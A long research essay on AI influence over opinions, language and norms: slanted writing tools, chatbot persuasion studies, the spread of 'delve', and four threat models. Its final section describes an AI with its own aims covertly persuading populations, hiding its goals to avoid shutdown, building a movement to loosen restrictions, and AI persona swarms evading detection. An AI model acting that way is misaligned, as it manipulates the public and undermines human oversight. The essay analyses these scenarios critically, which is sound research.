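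People writing alone usually start by searching their memory for something to say. With the tool, a suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished thinking. The writer then read it and considered whether they agreed, which takes less effort than composing a sentence. If they broadly agreed, they kept and adapted it, often by adding an example from their own life. One interviewee had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but kept several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote about the same subject to disagree with it.

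The session records show the same influence on a larger scale. Compared with unaided writers, people with the favourable tool wrote more about global connections, people with the critical tool wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and both groups covered a narrower range of subjects. On average they took 31 percent of their text from the tool but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, which fits the interviewees' accounts of spending much of their time reading suggestions.

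The interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they could not consider arguments the tool never offered. This may explain why the warnings in the other experiments failed. A writer who knows a tool is biased can check each suggestion, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a one-sided essay.

It is less clear how a one-sided essay changes the writer's opinion. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the tool's arguments fresher in their minds when the survey begins. If the last explanation is right, the effect would probably fade quickly, and a slow campaign could gain little from it.

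An assistant can distort opinions without anyone planning it. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 percent of the time, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases. Readers who did not know which version they were seeing rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

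Warnings did not help here either. Another group of writers read notices, such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but they edited no more often and liked the AI versions just as much. The experiment measured how writers came across to readers, so it does not show that the writers' own opinions changed. The result still matters for norms because people judge what others think partly from what they write. If many people used such assistants, readers could come to believe that other people hold firmer views than they do.

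### A warning that did work

A short notice partly protected people from being persuaded by a chatbot that argued with them openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political question with a chatbot, which usually argued against their initial view. Some first read a notice that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their opinions by 48 percent. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no measurable difference.

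How much the notice helped depends on how the results are combined. The 48 percent figure averages the percentage reductions across topics and types of argument. Combining the results in points gives a reduction of 2.1 on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who saw no notice. Either way, the notice helped more than the warnings about the writing tool did.

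One possible reason is that people arguing with a chatbot can treat it as an opponent once they know it may be trying to persuade them, while people writing an essay are developing their own case with a tool that appears to be helping. But the experiments also used different models, topics and wording, and nobody seems to have tested the same warning in both settings. If this explanation is right, a notice would protect people less from biased writing assistants, whose influence they are also less likely to spot.

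### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on open persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, typically for about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The most effective instruction to the models was to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, so the personal profiles that GoLaxy reportedly collected may be less useful than they seem. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

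*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without knowing which, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the partner's position, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

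| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses for persuading people. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

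The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups, partners who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

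This also helps to explain why an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found that a chatbot was about as persuasive on immigration as a three-minute video of a teacher. That chatbot typically wrote only 258 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the later AI wrote in an average reply. It was also an older model, instructed to focus more on listening and building rapport than on supplying facts.

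If the AI's advantage depends on how many claims it makes, a slow covert campaign could not easily use it. An assistant that makes 37 claims for one side in a quarter of an hour is obviously arguing. To lean too slightly for users to notice, it would have to say much less, so it would probably move them by much less than 13.9 points. The writing tool did move opinions by a similar amount with short phrases, but its suggestions were also consistently one-sided.

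Changing an opinion is also different from changing behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that talking to an AI made people more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot could therefore shift what people say they believe without much effect on what they do, or get supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

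In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part and told them to hold a conversation. Chen and colleagues argue that outside a study, the hard part is getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. They estimate that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods are much easier to expand. A company whose assistant people already use would not have to find people to talk to it. But its users mostly want help with other things, and might stop using an assistant that kept arguing about politics.

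### How much of the effect lasts

In three of these experiments, researchers questioned people again later. A much smaller share of the immediate effect remained after ten months than after one.

| Experiment | Persuader | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | AI | one month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | AI | five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Video of a teacher | five weeks | 56% |
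| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI | ten months (median) | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | People | ten months (median) | 5% |

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues heard back from 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies with an AI or a person. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

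This doesn't establish that opinions formed by talking to an AI last longer, because a larger effect is easier to detect after it has shrunk. If the human persuaders had also kept 14 percent of their effect, about one point would have remained, which is within the margin of error of the researchers' estimate. In a separate test, the AI raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

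Other experiments differ on how long the effects of a single conversation last. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one chatbot conversation reduced hostility between political camps only briefly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found no fading over two weeks. Its 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and discussed them with a chatbot. For half of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later.

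This experiment is closer to a covert campaign because the chatbot concealed its aim, but it is weak evidence. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say further checks rule out this explanation. They also infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, but that doesn't directly measure whether they noticed it.

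### What a year of conversations could add up to

People use the same assistant repeatedly, so small effects that partly last could build up. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month for a year on the same issue, each conversation moves their opinion by 12.9 points, and the effects add together. The total remaining one month after the last conversation depends on how the effects fade.

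Suppose 40 percent of the remaining effect survives each month. The latest conversation then contributes 12.9 × 0.40 = 5.2 points, the one before it 12.9 × 0.40² = 2.1 points, and the one before that 0.8. All twelve add up to about 9 points. Another year of conversations would add almost nothing, because the old effects would fade as fast as new ones arrived.

But if effects really faded at that rate, about a hundredth of one percent would be left after ten months, and the follow-up found 14 percent. A curve on which fading slows down over time can match both observations:

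retention after t months = 0.40 × t^(−0.456)

This is called a power curve, and it gives 40 percent retention after one month and 14 percent after ten. The latest conversation still contributes 5.2 points, but the one before it now contributes 3.8 and the oldest contributes 1.7. The total is about 31 points, more than three times the total from the other calculation, although both assume the same retention after one month.

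The 31-point total is very uncertain. The curve joins two experiments that used different models and different people. The ten-month figure is also imprecise, and the two ends of its margin of error give totals of about 14 and 45 points.

Adding the effects together probably overstates the total as well. A person who already rates a policy at 80 out of 100 can move only 20 points further, yet twelve conversations whose effects never faded would add 155 points. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already leaned towards its position, which may partly reflect this ceiling. Later conversations would also repeat many of the same claims, and if people are persuaded mostly by new information, the repeated claims should move them less. People would also hear opposing views from friends, news reports and other chatbots. The measured fading already includes some of that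 opposition, but people might meet more of it as their opinions moved away from those of the people around them.

Repeated use could also make an assistant more persuasive. Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed came to trust the tool so much that they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end, but three others found it increasingly irritating.

If an assistant leaned only slightly, and each conversation moved opinion by 1 point instead of 12.9, the same calculations would give total shifts of about 0.7 and 2.4 points. An average shift of 2 points across a whole country could still decide a close election. But nobody knows whether such small effects fade in the same way as large ones, or whether they build up at all. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

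### Trials lasting days or weeks

The closest studies of repeated use measured how people felt about AI, not their political opinions. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots had information about the person from a survey or earlier conversations. Repeated use had more effect than this information on how competent and useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. But the study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, and some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day.

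Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a longer study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, in which 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations had turned personal. In separate short experiments, even people who had asked to talk to a human became more willing to choose an AI after talking to one.

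Norms partly determine whom people confide in, so this is some evidence that regular use of a chatbot can slowly change a habit shaped by norms. However, the researchers were not testing a campaign, and a change in individual preferences becomes a new norm only if people come to expect it of each other. The result also doesn't show that an assistant could change opinions on taxes or immigration in the same way. People in the study learned what it was like to confide in an AI by doing it, but they couldn't test a claim about immigration that way.

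Researchers could test whether political effects build up by randomly assigning people to have one, six or twelve conversations about the same issue over a year, and comparing them with people who talked to a neutral chatbot. They would need to keep asking for opinions for months after the last conversation. Another group could use an assistant that leaned slightly while helping with ordinary work and never argued openly. That group would come closest to the influence people fear, but its effect would probably be the smallest. If the effect were 1 point and individual opinions varied by about 25 points, a simple comparison would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

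## Chatbot vocabulary in human speech and writing

The experiments on biased assistants measured opinions in a few thousand people at a time, but researchers can track vocabulary across a whole profession. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words that the chatbot overused, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", spread quickly through scientific writing and, to a lesser extent, into speech.

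This is a case of drift, a gradual change in opinion, language or norms across a population, whatever its cause. Nobody seems to have planned it. The models probably use these words so often because of a stage of training in which people rate their answers, according to research summarised in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026).

### Counting surplus words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compared word use in 15.1 million abstracts of scientific papers with what earlier years would have predicted, just as statisticians estimated the toll of the COVID pandemic by comparing actual deaths with expected deaths. For each word, the study extended the 2021–2022 trend in a straight line to 2024 and compared the result with the actual share of abstracts containing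 that word. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 5.2 percent of all abstracts.

New research topics also change vocabulary, but they mostly bring in new nouns. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words appeared much more often than expected, and almost all of them related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454 such words. Of these, 379 were matters of style, mostly verbs, and no event in medicine would explain a sudden preference for "showcasing" over "showing".

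If AI caused the whole surplus, the surplus also gives a minimum for the share of texts that passed through a model. Kobak and colleagues combined many words and put that minimum at 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, raised it with a correction:

minimum share = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Here q is the share of texts that contain the word and p is the share that the earlier trend predicts. In December 2025, 50 percent of biomedical abstracts contained "these", a surplus of 17 points over the 33 percent that the trend predicted. An AI-assisted abstract that would have contained "these" anyway adds nothing to this surplus. Dividing the surplus by the 67 percent of abstracts that would not have contained the word gives 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues used a large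 set of words and the full text of 1.19 million papers to estimate that 89 percent of papers showed signs of AI assistance by the end of 2025.

These words have undoubtedly become more common, but estimates of the share of papers written with chatbot help depend heavily on the method. Lee tried two methods on Korean abstracts from 2026. A cautious one gave a minimum of 33 percent, and the one Holzwarth and colleagues used gave 72 percent. The cautious figure fell to about 15 percent when Lee counted only clearly stylistic words, so changes in what Korean researchers study may account for part of the 33 percent.

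The change extends beyond English and beyond science. The Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4 percent of abstracts in 2026, against an expected 5.3 percent. The Korean rise began about a year after the English one. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words favoured by models had also become more common in news writing, though the increase was smaller than in scientific English. Similar words that models do not favour had not become more common.

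None of these counts shows that anyone's own vocabulary changed. A biologist can add "delves" to the scientific literature just by pasting in a paragraph from ChatGPT. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish pasted words from words that people have picked up, and they suspect that pasting has a much larger effect.

### Podcasts and a picture game

People can't paste chatbot text into unscripted speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), since extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they had its models edit thousands of texts written by people and recorded which words became more common.

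They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, using a weighted mix of other words whose use had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out close synonyms because ChatGPT might have affected those too.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" in about 44 percent more episodes than the mix predicted (range 22 to 63 percent). The increase was about 30 percent on education and business podcasts and 9 percent in a sample of all kinds of podcasts, while the word became slightly less common on sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and 8 became less common (2 clearly). The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if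 ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker result. It compared 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. It looked for 34 words associated with AI and found 20 of them. Together, these 20 became about 23 percent more common, while 87 synonyms barely changed on average. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but this was not statistically significant because speakers used it only about 30 times in the earlier episodes and 50 times in the later ones. Lex Fridman's podcast also grew from about a fifth of the words to almost a third, which could have shifted the results by itself.

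Even a large percentage rise in the use of a rare word is a small change in how people talk. The increase in Anderson and colleagues' data amounts to one extra "delve" about every 44 episodes.

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. In their experiment, 496 people played a game in which they had to pick out the picture a chatbot was describing. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

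Random assignment makes this good evidence that people pick up words from chatbots, though the researchers tested participants only minutes later. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to each other. A single conversation with a chatbot therefore seems to affect someone's language no more than a conversation with a person would. But millions of people talk to the same few models, which push them all towards the same words.

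### The rise and fall of "delve"

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the scientific publisher MDPI. The table shows the share of articles that contained each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
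| underscore | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

"Delve" lost more than half of its share in a year. Of the 80 terms tracked, 30 fell in 2025, but others kept rising. "Delve" fell further in speech. In the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, speakers used it 15 percent less than predicted from the comparison mix on science podcasts, and 35 percent less in the sample of all podcasts.

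One explanation is that writers began to avoid the word. In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that suggested a text was written with ChatGPT. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and several of the listed words began to decline almost immediately in the abstracts of new papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. ChatGPT also overuses "significant", but hardly anyone would find that word suspicious, and its use kept rising. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline came too quickly to be caused by a new model.

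Newer models use "delve" less, however. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, weeks after the lists appeared, and Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for the word. Some later models remove it from text they are asked to edit. Lee found that the Korean marker words also changed between 2025 and 2026, as new generations of models came out. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) found a similar decline in research proposals at two funding agencies, but concludes that its data can't separate the effect of newer models from that of writers who know which words people watch for.

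Both explanations are probably right. The timing suggests that avoidance started the decline, and newer models would then have continued it. The podcasts also point to avoidance, because the use of "delve" in them fell below its old level. If models had merely stopped promoting the word, its use should have drifted back to that level, whereas speakers worried about sounding like ChatGPT have a reason to use it less than before. Newer models could also have contributed to the drop in speech by removing "delve" from much of what people read.

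A third possibility is that ChatGPT only sped up existing trends. Anderson and colleagues note that many of its favourite words were becoming more common before 2022. Broader changes in style may also have started earlier. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined all 14,262 papers from a major computing conference since 1982 and found that the move towards longer words and harder sentences began before researchers could have used a chatbot. But the excess-word method already allows for earlier trends, and such a trend would not explain why "delve" suddenly jumped and then fell.

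"Delve" declined because each AI-assisted paper used fewer telltale words, not because people were using AI less. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimated how often each word appears in the assisted papers alone. "Delve" became rarer in those papers after mid-2024, while the share of papers written with assistance kept growing and passed half during 2025.

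People could therefore reverse this influence once they had noticed it, but they had unusual advantages, since researchers had named the word, it had easy substitutes, and using it had become embarrassing. Less notorious chatbot words such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common in podcasts. If a model regularly left out one side of an argument, its users would have no single word to avoid.

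The word "underscore" had one of the largest increases in the MDPI articles, yet Yakura and colleagues found that it became less common in podcasts. Much of the change in writing probably doesn't reflect a change in the writers' own vocabulary.

### Whether new words bring new values

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that language models reduce variety in how people think as well as in the words they use. Because a model predicts likely text, it favours common phrasing, and its training data overrepresents wealthy English-speaking countries. Users adopt its phrasing, then its perspective and its way of reasoning. Their writing becomes training data for later models, which reduces variety further.

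Some of the studies they review support the early steps. When Indians used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food, their essays became more like those of Americans and lost details such as local rituals. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more ideas, but the ideas differed less from one person to the next. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with a model contained about half as many pronouns, because impersonal arguments had replaced arguments from personal experience. Using a model therefore changed the kinds of reasons the essays gave as well as their style.

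Yalda Daryani, a psychologist who works with Dehghani and Sourati, says in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* that AI systems' answers also favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. If people pick up a word like "mug" from a chatbot without noticing, they might pick up the values in its answers in the same way.

But most of this evidence concerns text that people wrote with a model's help, so it doesn't show that they think more alike when they aren't using one. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet followed regular users long enough to see whether their reasoning changes. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions to study how chatbots might shift a group's opinions. Language models played the people too, so the results can suggest hypotheses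 about human groups but aren't evidence about them.

Kosch and colleagues found an exception to the claim that language is becoming more uniform: the vocabulary of papers at one conference became more varied in the years when AI use spread. The papers shared more phrases from 2021 onwards, but the amount of shared phrasing had returned to its historical level by 2026. Evidence from one conference isn't conclusive, but a strong homogenising effect should have appeared early there, because computer scientists were among the first to adopt these tools.

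There is also good reason to expect words to spread more easily than convictions. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes no effort and contradicts nothing else a person believes. A view on immigration or religion is tied to a person's experience, friends and loyalties, and the people around them will often object if it changes. During the pandemic, almost everyone started saying "lockdown", including people who were furious about lockdowns.

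The spread of "delve" is therefore strong evidence that chatbots reach a huge number of people and that people pick up some of what they write, at least for a while, but it is weak evidence that chatbots change people's values. Researchers could test whether the two effects are linked by giving people assistants with every combination of different vocabularies and opinions, then checking whether those who pick up an assistant's words are also more likely to adopt its views. The experiments with slanted writing tools give more reason for concern because they measured opinions directly.

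## Four ways AI could run a slow campaign, tested against the record

People who worry about AI and culture describe four main threats, and they often imagine that someone, or something, is in charge. A state or company could use AI agents to staff front organizations for years. A developer, an employee or a government could bias an assistant that millions of people already use. An AI with aims of its own could try to change what people value. Norms could also drift without anyone steering them as AI produces more of culture. Nobody planned the spread of "delve", for example.

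AI might remove several limits that earlier sponsors faced. Sponsors had to pay skilled people, any of whom could leak, as the CIA learned when a student fundraiser took a memo to *Ramparts*. Their recruits had their own agendas, like the members of the Congress for Cultural Freedom in Cuba who helped Castro. Sponsors also rarely knew whether they were succeeding, because their officers sent home press clippings instead of evidence of what people believed.

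### Fronts and personas staffed by AI

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that one operator will be able to run a "swarm" of thousands of AI personas (*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, 2026). The personas would coordinate in real time, join communities that seemed receptive, and vary their style to evade software that looks for copied posts. They would constantly test messages and reuse the ones that worked. Because they don't need rest, they could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk.

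The main danger for norms is false consensus, because a swarm could shift a norm by looking like a majority, without winning any arguments.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision held back the Internet Research Agency's trolls on Twitter, and that language models remove all three limits. The record supports only part of this. Labour limited earlier campaigns, and operators who use AI now publish more. But in one study, a tenth of the Twitter users received nearly all the Russian posts, and reducing the labour of writing them would not have made the other nine tenths read them.

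Using AI also leaves fewer people who could leak, but a front that wants experts with real reputations still has to recruit people, and operators still have to avoid the kind of paperwork that exposed the Russian front in Latin America. AI personas should be easier to direct than novelists, though Schroeder and colleagues warn that large groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon their operators' rules.

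AI would improve feedback less than it seems. Operators can learn within hours which of two messages gets more clicks. But they would need to survey roughly 39,000 people per message to learn reliably which one moves beliefs half a point further a year later, assuming individual opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points. Without such surveys, they will mostly select messages that attract attention.

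This threat also depends on attention, since personas that nobody reads can't create a consensus. A swarm could get around this by choosing small communities. Fifty personas added to a forum with 200 active members would make up a fifth of the voices. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. Only about 36 percent of people there used the internet in 2025, but they include many journalists, civil servants and teachers, who may repeat what they read online to people who never saw it. The CIA's magazines relied on the same kind of indirect influence, and nobody has shown how much of it reached the public.

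There is still little evidence that swarms work. The paper on Africa, published in October 2026, reports no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and predicts that people working with AI will run such operations first. The earlier paper acknowledges that field experiments have found at most modest changes in attitudes.

### An assistant that someone has tilted

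A popular AI assistant already has an audience, and outsiders may struggle to notice if someone slants its answers. When a newspaper slants a story, its rivals can point this out in public. But *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) notes that conversations with an AI are private, so there is no common forum for challenging its slant.

Most of the best-known documented cases of chatbots being steered involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A developer can steer a chatbot through its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt. For a few hours it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a user asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking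 About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), it added that someone had circumvented its review process. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, and it has since published its prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

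Musk was open about wanting other changes. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became low fertility rates, which matched Musk's views. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had a new instruction to assume that some information from the media was biased. The same week, xAI removed an instruction after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Users then found that the next version, Grok 4, searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions. AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* says xAI appears to have removed this behaviour in a quiet update.

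These changes did not reliably make Grok more conservative. The *New York Times* tested Grok with 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the newspaper's findings quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Americans who rated the major models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing, according to *AI’s Political Architecture*. Apparently, an owner can change a particular answer quickly, but changing a model's general outlook is much harder.

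Governments also make demands. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". President Trump signed an executive order saying chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Democrats feared it would tilt them to the right, according to a *Washington Post* article carried by Jewish World Review. Both governments published their demands, but a user still can't tell which answers they affected. Grisold and Schneider also cite suspicions that governments covertly "groom" models by manipulating their training text.

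AI removes most of the labour and cost here, since one person can edit a prompt. The operator also gets better feedback than from a swarm, because users often reveal their opinions in later conversations. But staff can still leak, and a company that trains a popular model employs many people who might notice a slant in its answers.

People caught the tilt in Grok quickly, and rivals have a reason to look for tilts in each other's models. In December 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics on users, and Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that Vance was ignoring the one owner who had been caught doing it. But the known cases are probably the clumsiest, just as the known covert campaigns exclude any that escaped detection. A developer could also create the tilt during training, leaving no written instruction to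 find. Most people who used a slanted writing tool in experiments did not think it had influenced them. However, a tilt slight enough to stay hidden would probably have a smaller effect than those tools did, and nobody appears to have measured whether any of Grok's changes altered its users' opinions.

### An AI with aims of its own

An AI with unusual aims might gain more by persuading people than by hiding its aims until it could seize power, which is the strategy some discussions of AI risk assume. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over the world but could almost certainly shift human values 1 percent of the way towards its own. If it values that shift at 1 percent of total control, persuasion is worth about ten times as much to it as an attempted takeover. An AI that talked to billions of people could argue for its values openly or take them for granted in its answers, and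 it could start long before it was capable of a takeover.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post on an online forum, describes a more secretive version. An AI that understands people very well decides that seizing physical power is too risky, because people would shut it down if they noticed, so it builds a movement instead. It offers believers something like a religion, tells the middle class that partnership with AI brings prosperity, and suggests to elites that resistance is pointless. As the movement grows, institutions adapt to it and society loosens its restrictions on AI.

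The post describes its argument as very uncertain, and the argument depends on two conditions. AI must remain for a long time at a level where it can manipulate whole populations but can't seize power, and one system must be far ahead of the rest. The post also claims that perhaps 25 to 30 percent of the public readily adopt fanatical new beliefs. The German surveys give some reason to doubt that figure, since only about a tenth of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites decades later, although the share was probably higher in 1945.

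An AI working alone would have no staff who needed to be paid or who might leak its plan. But it would have to pursue the plan for decades, while developers replace their models every few months. If a company released two versions a year, and each had a 90 percent chance of inheriting the aim, the aim would have about a 1.5 percent chance of surviving for 20 years (0.90^40). If each version had a 99 percent chance of inheriting it, the chance of survival would be about 67 percent. Nobody knows the real chance of inheritance, and an AI that helped to train its successor might be able to raise it.

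Models' moral judgements change between versions. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helped another or refused to. Nearly all the models agreed on how to treat people with good reputations, but they disagreed about whether it was acceptable to refuse help to someone with a bad reputation. Versions from the same company sometimes differed sharply, and extra instructions shifted the judgements of several models. A model trained to hide an aim might keep it more consistently than these models kept their judgements, but the results give no reason to assume that a new version will have the same values as the last.

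Retraining is therefore a serious objection to this threat. The best reply, from a commenter on the post, is that an AI company could hold the plan itself and order a capable model to sway the public. It could then give the same order to each new version, just as the Congress kept the same organiser while editors came and went. But that would be a tilted assistant, for which there is already better evidence.

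### Drift with nobody steering

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat that needs no sponsor. It treats beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, they have needed people to hold them and pass them on. Harmful ideas could still spread, but the worst tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed. If AI systems create, select and pass on much of culture, ideas may spread because machines handle them easily, whether or not they are good for people.

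Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the actual harm was small, but the example suggests that a pattern can survive retraining by spreading through public text, even when no one is trying to preserve it.

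They also expect AI to speed up cultural change, giving societies less time to develop resistance to harmful ideas. Human culture might flourish and still lose influence, which they say has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. In the worst case, people would permanently lose the ability to steer their culture.

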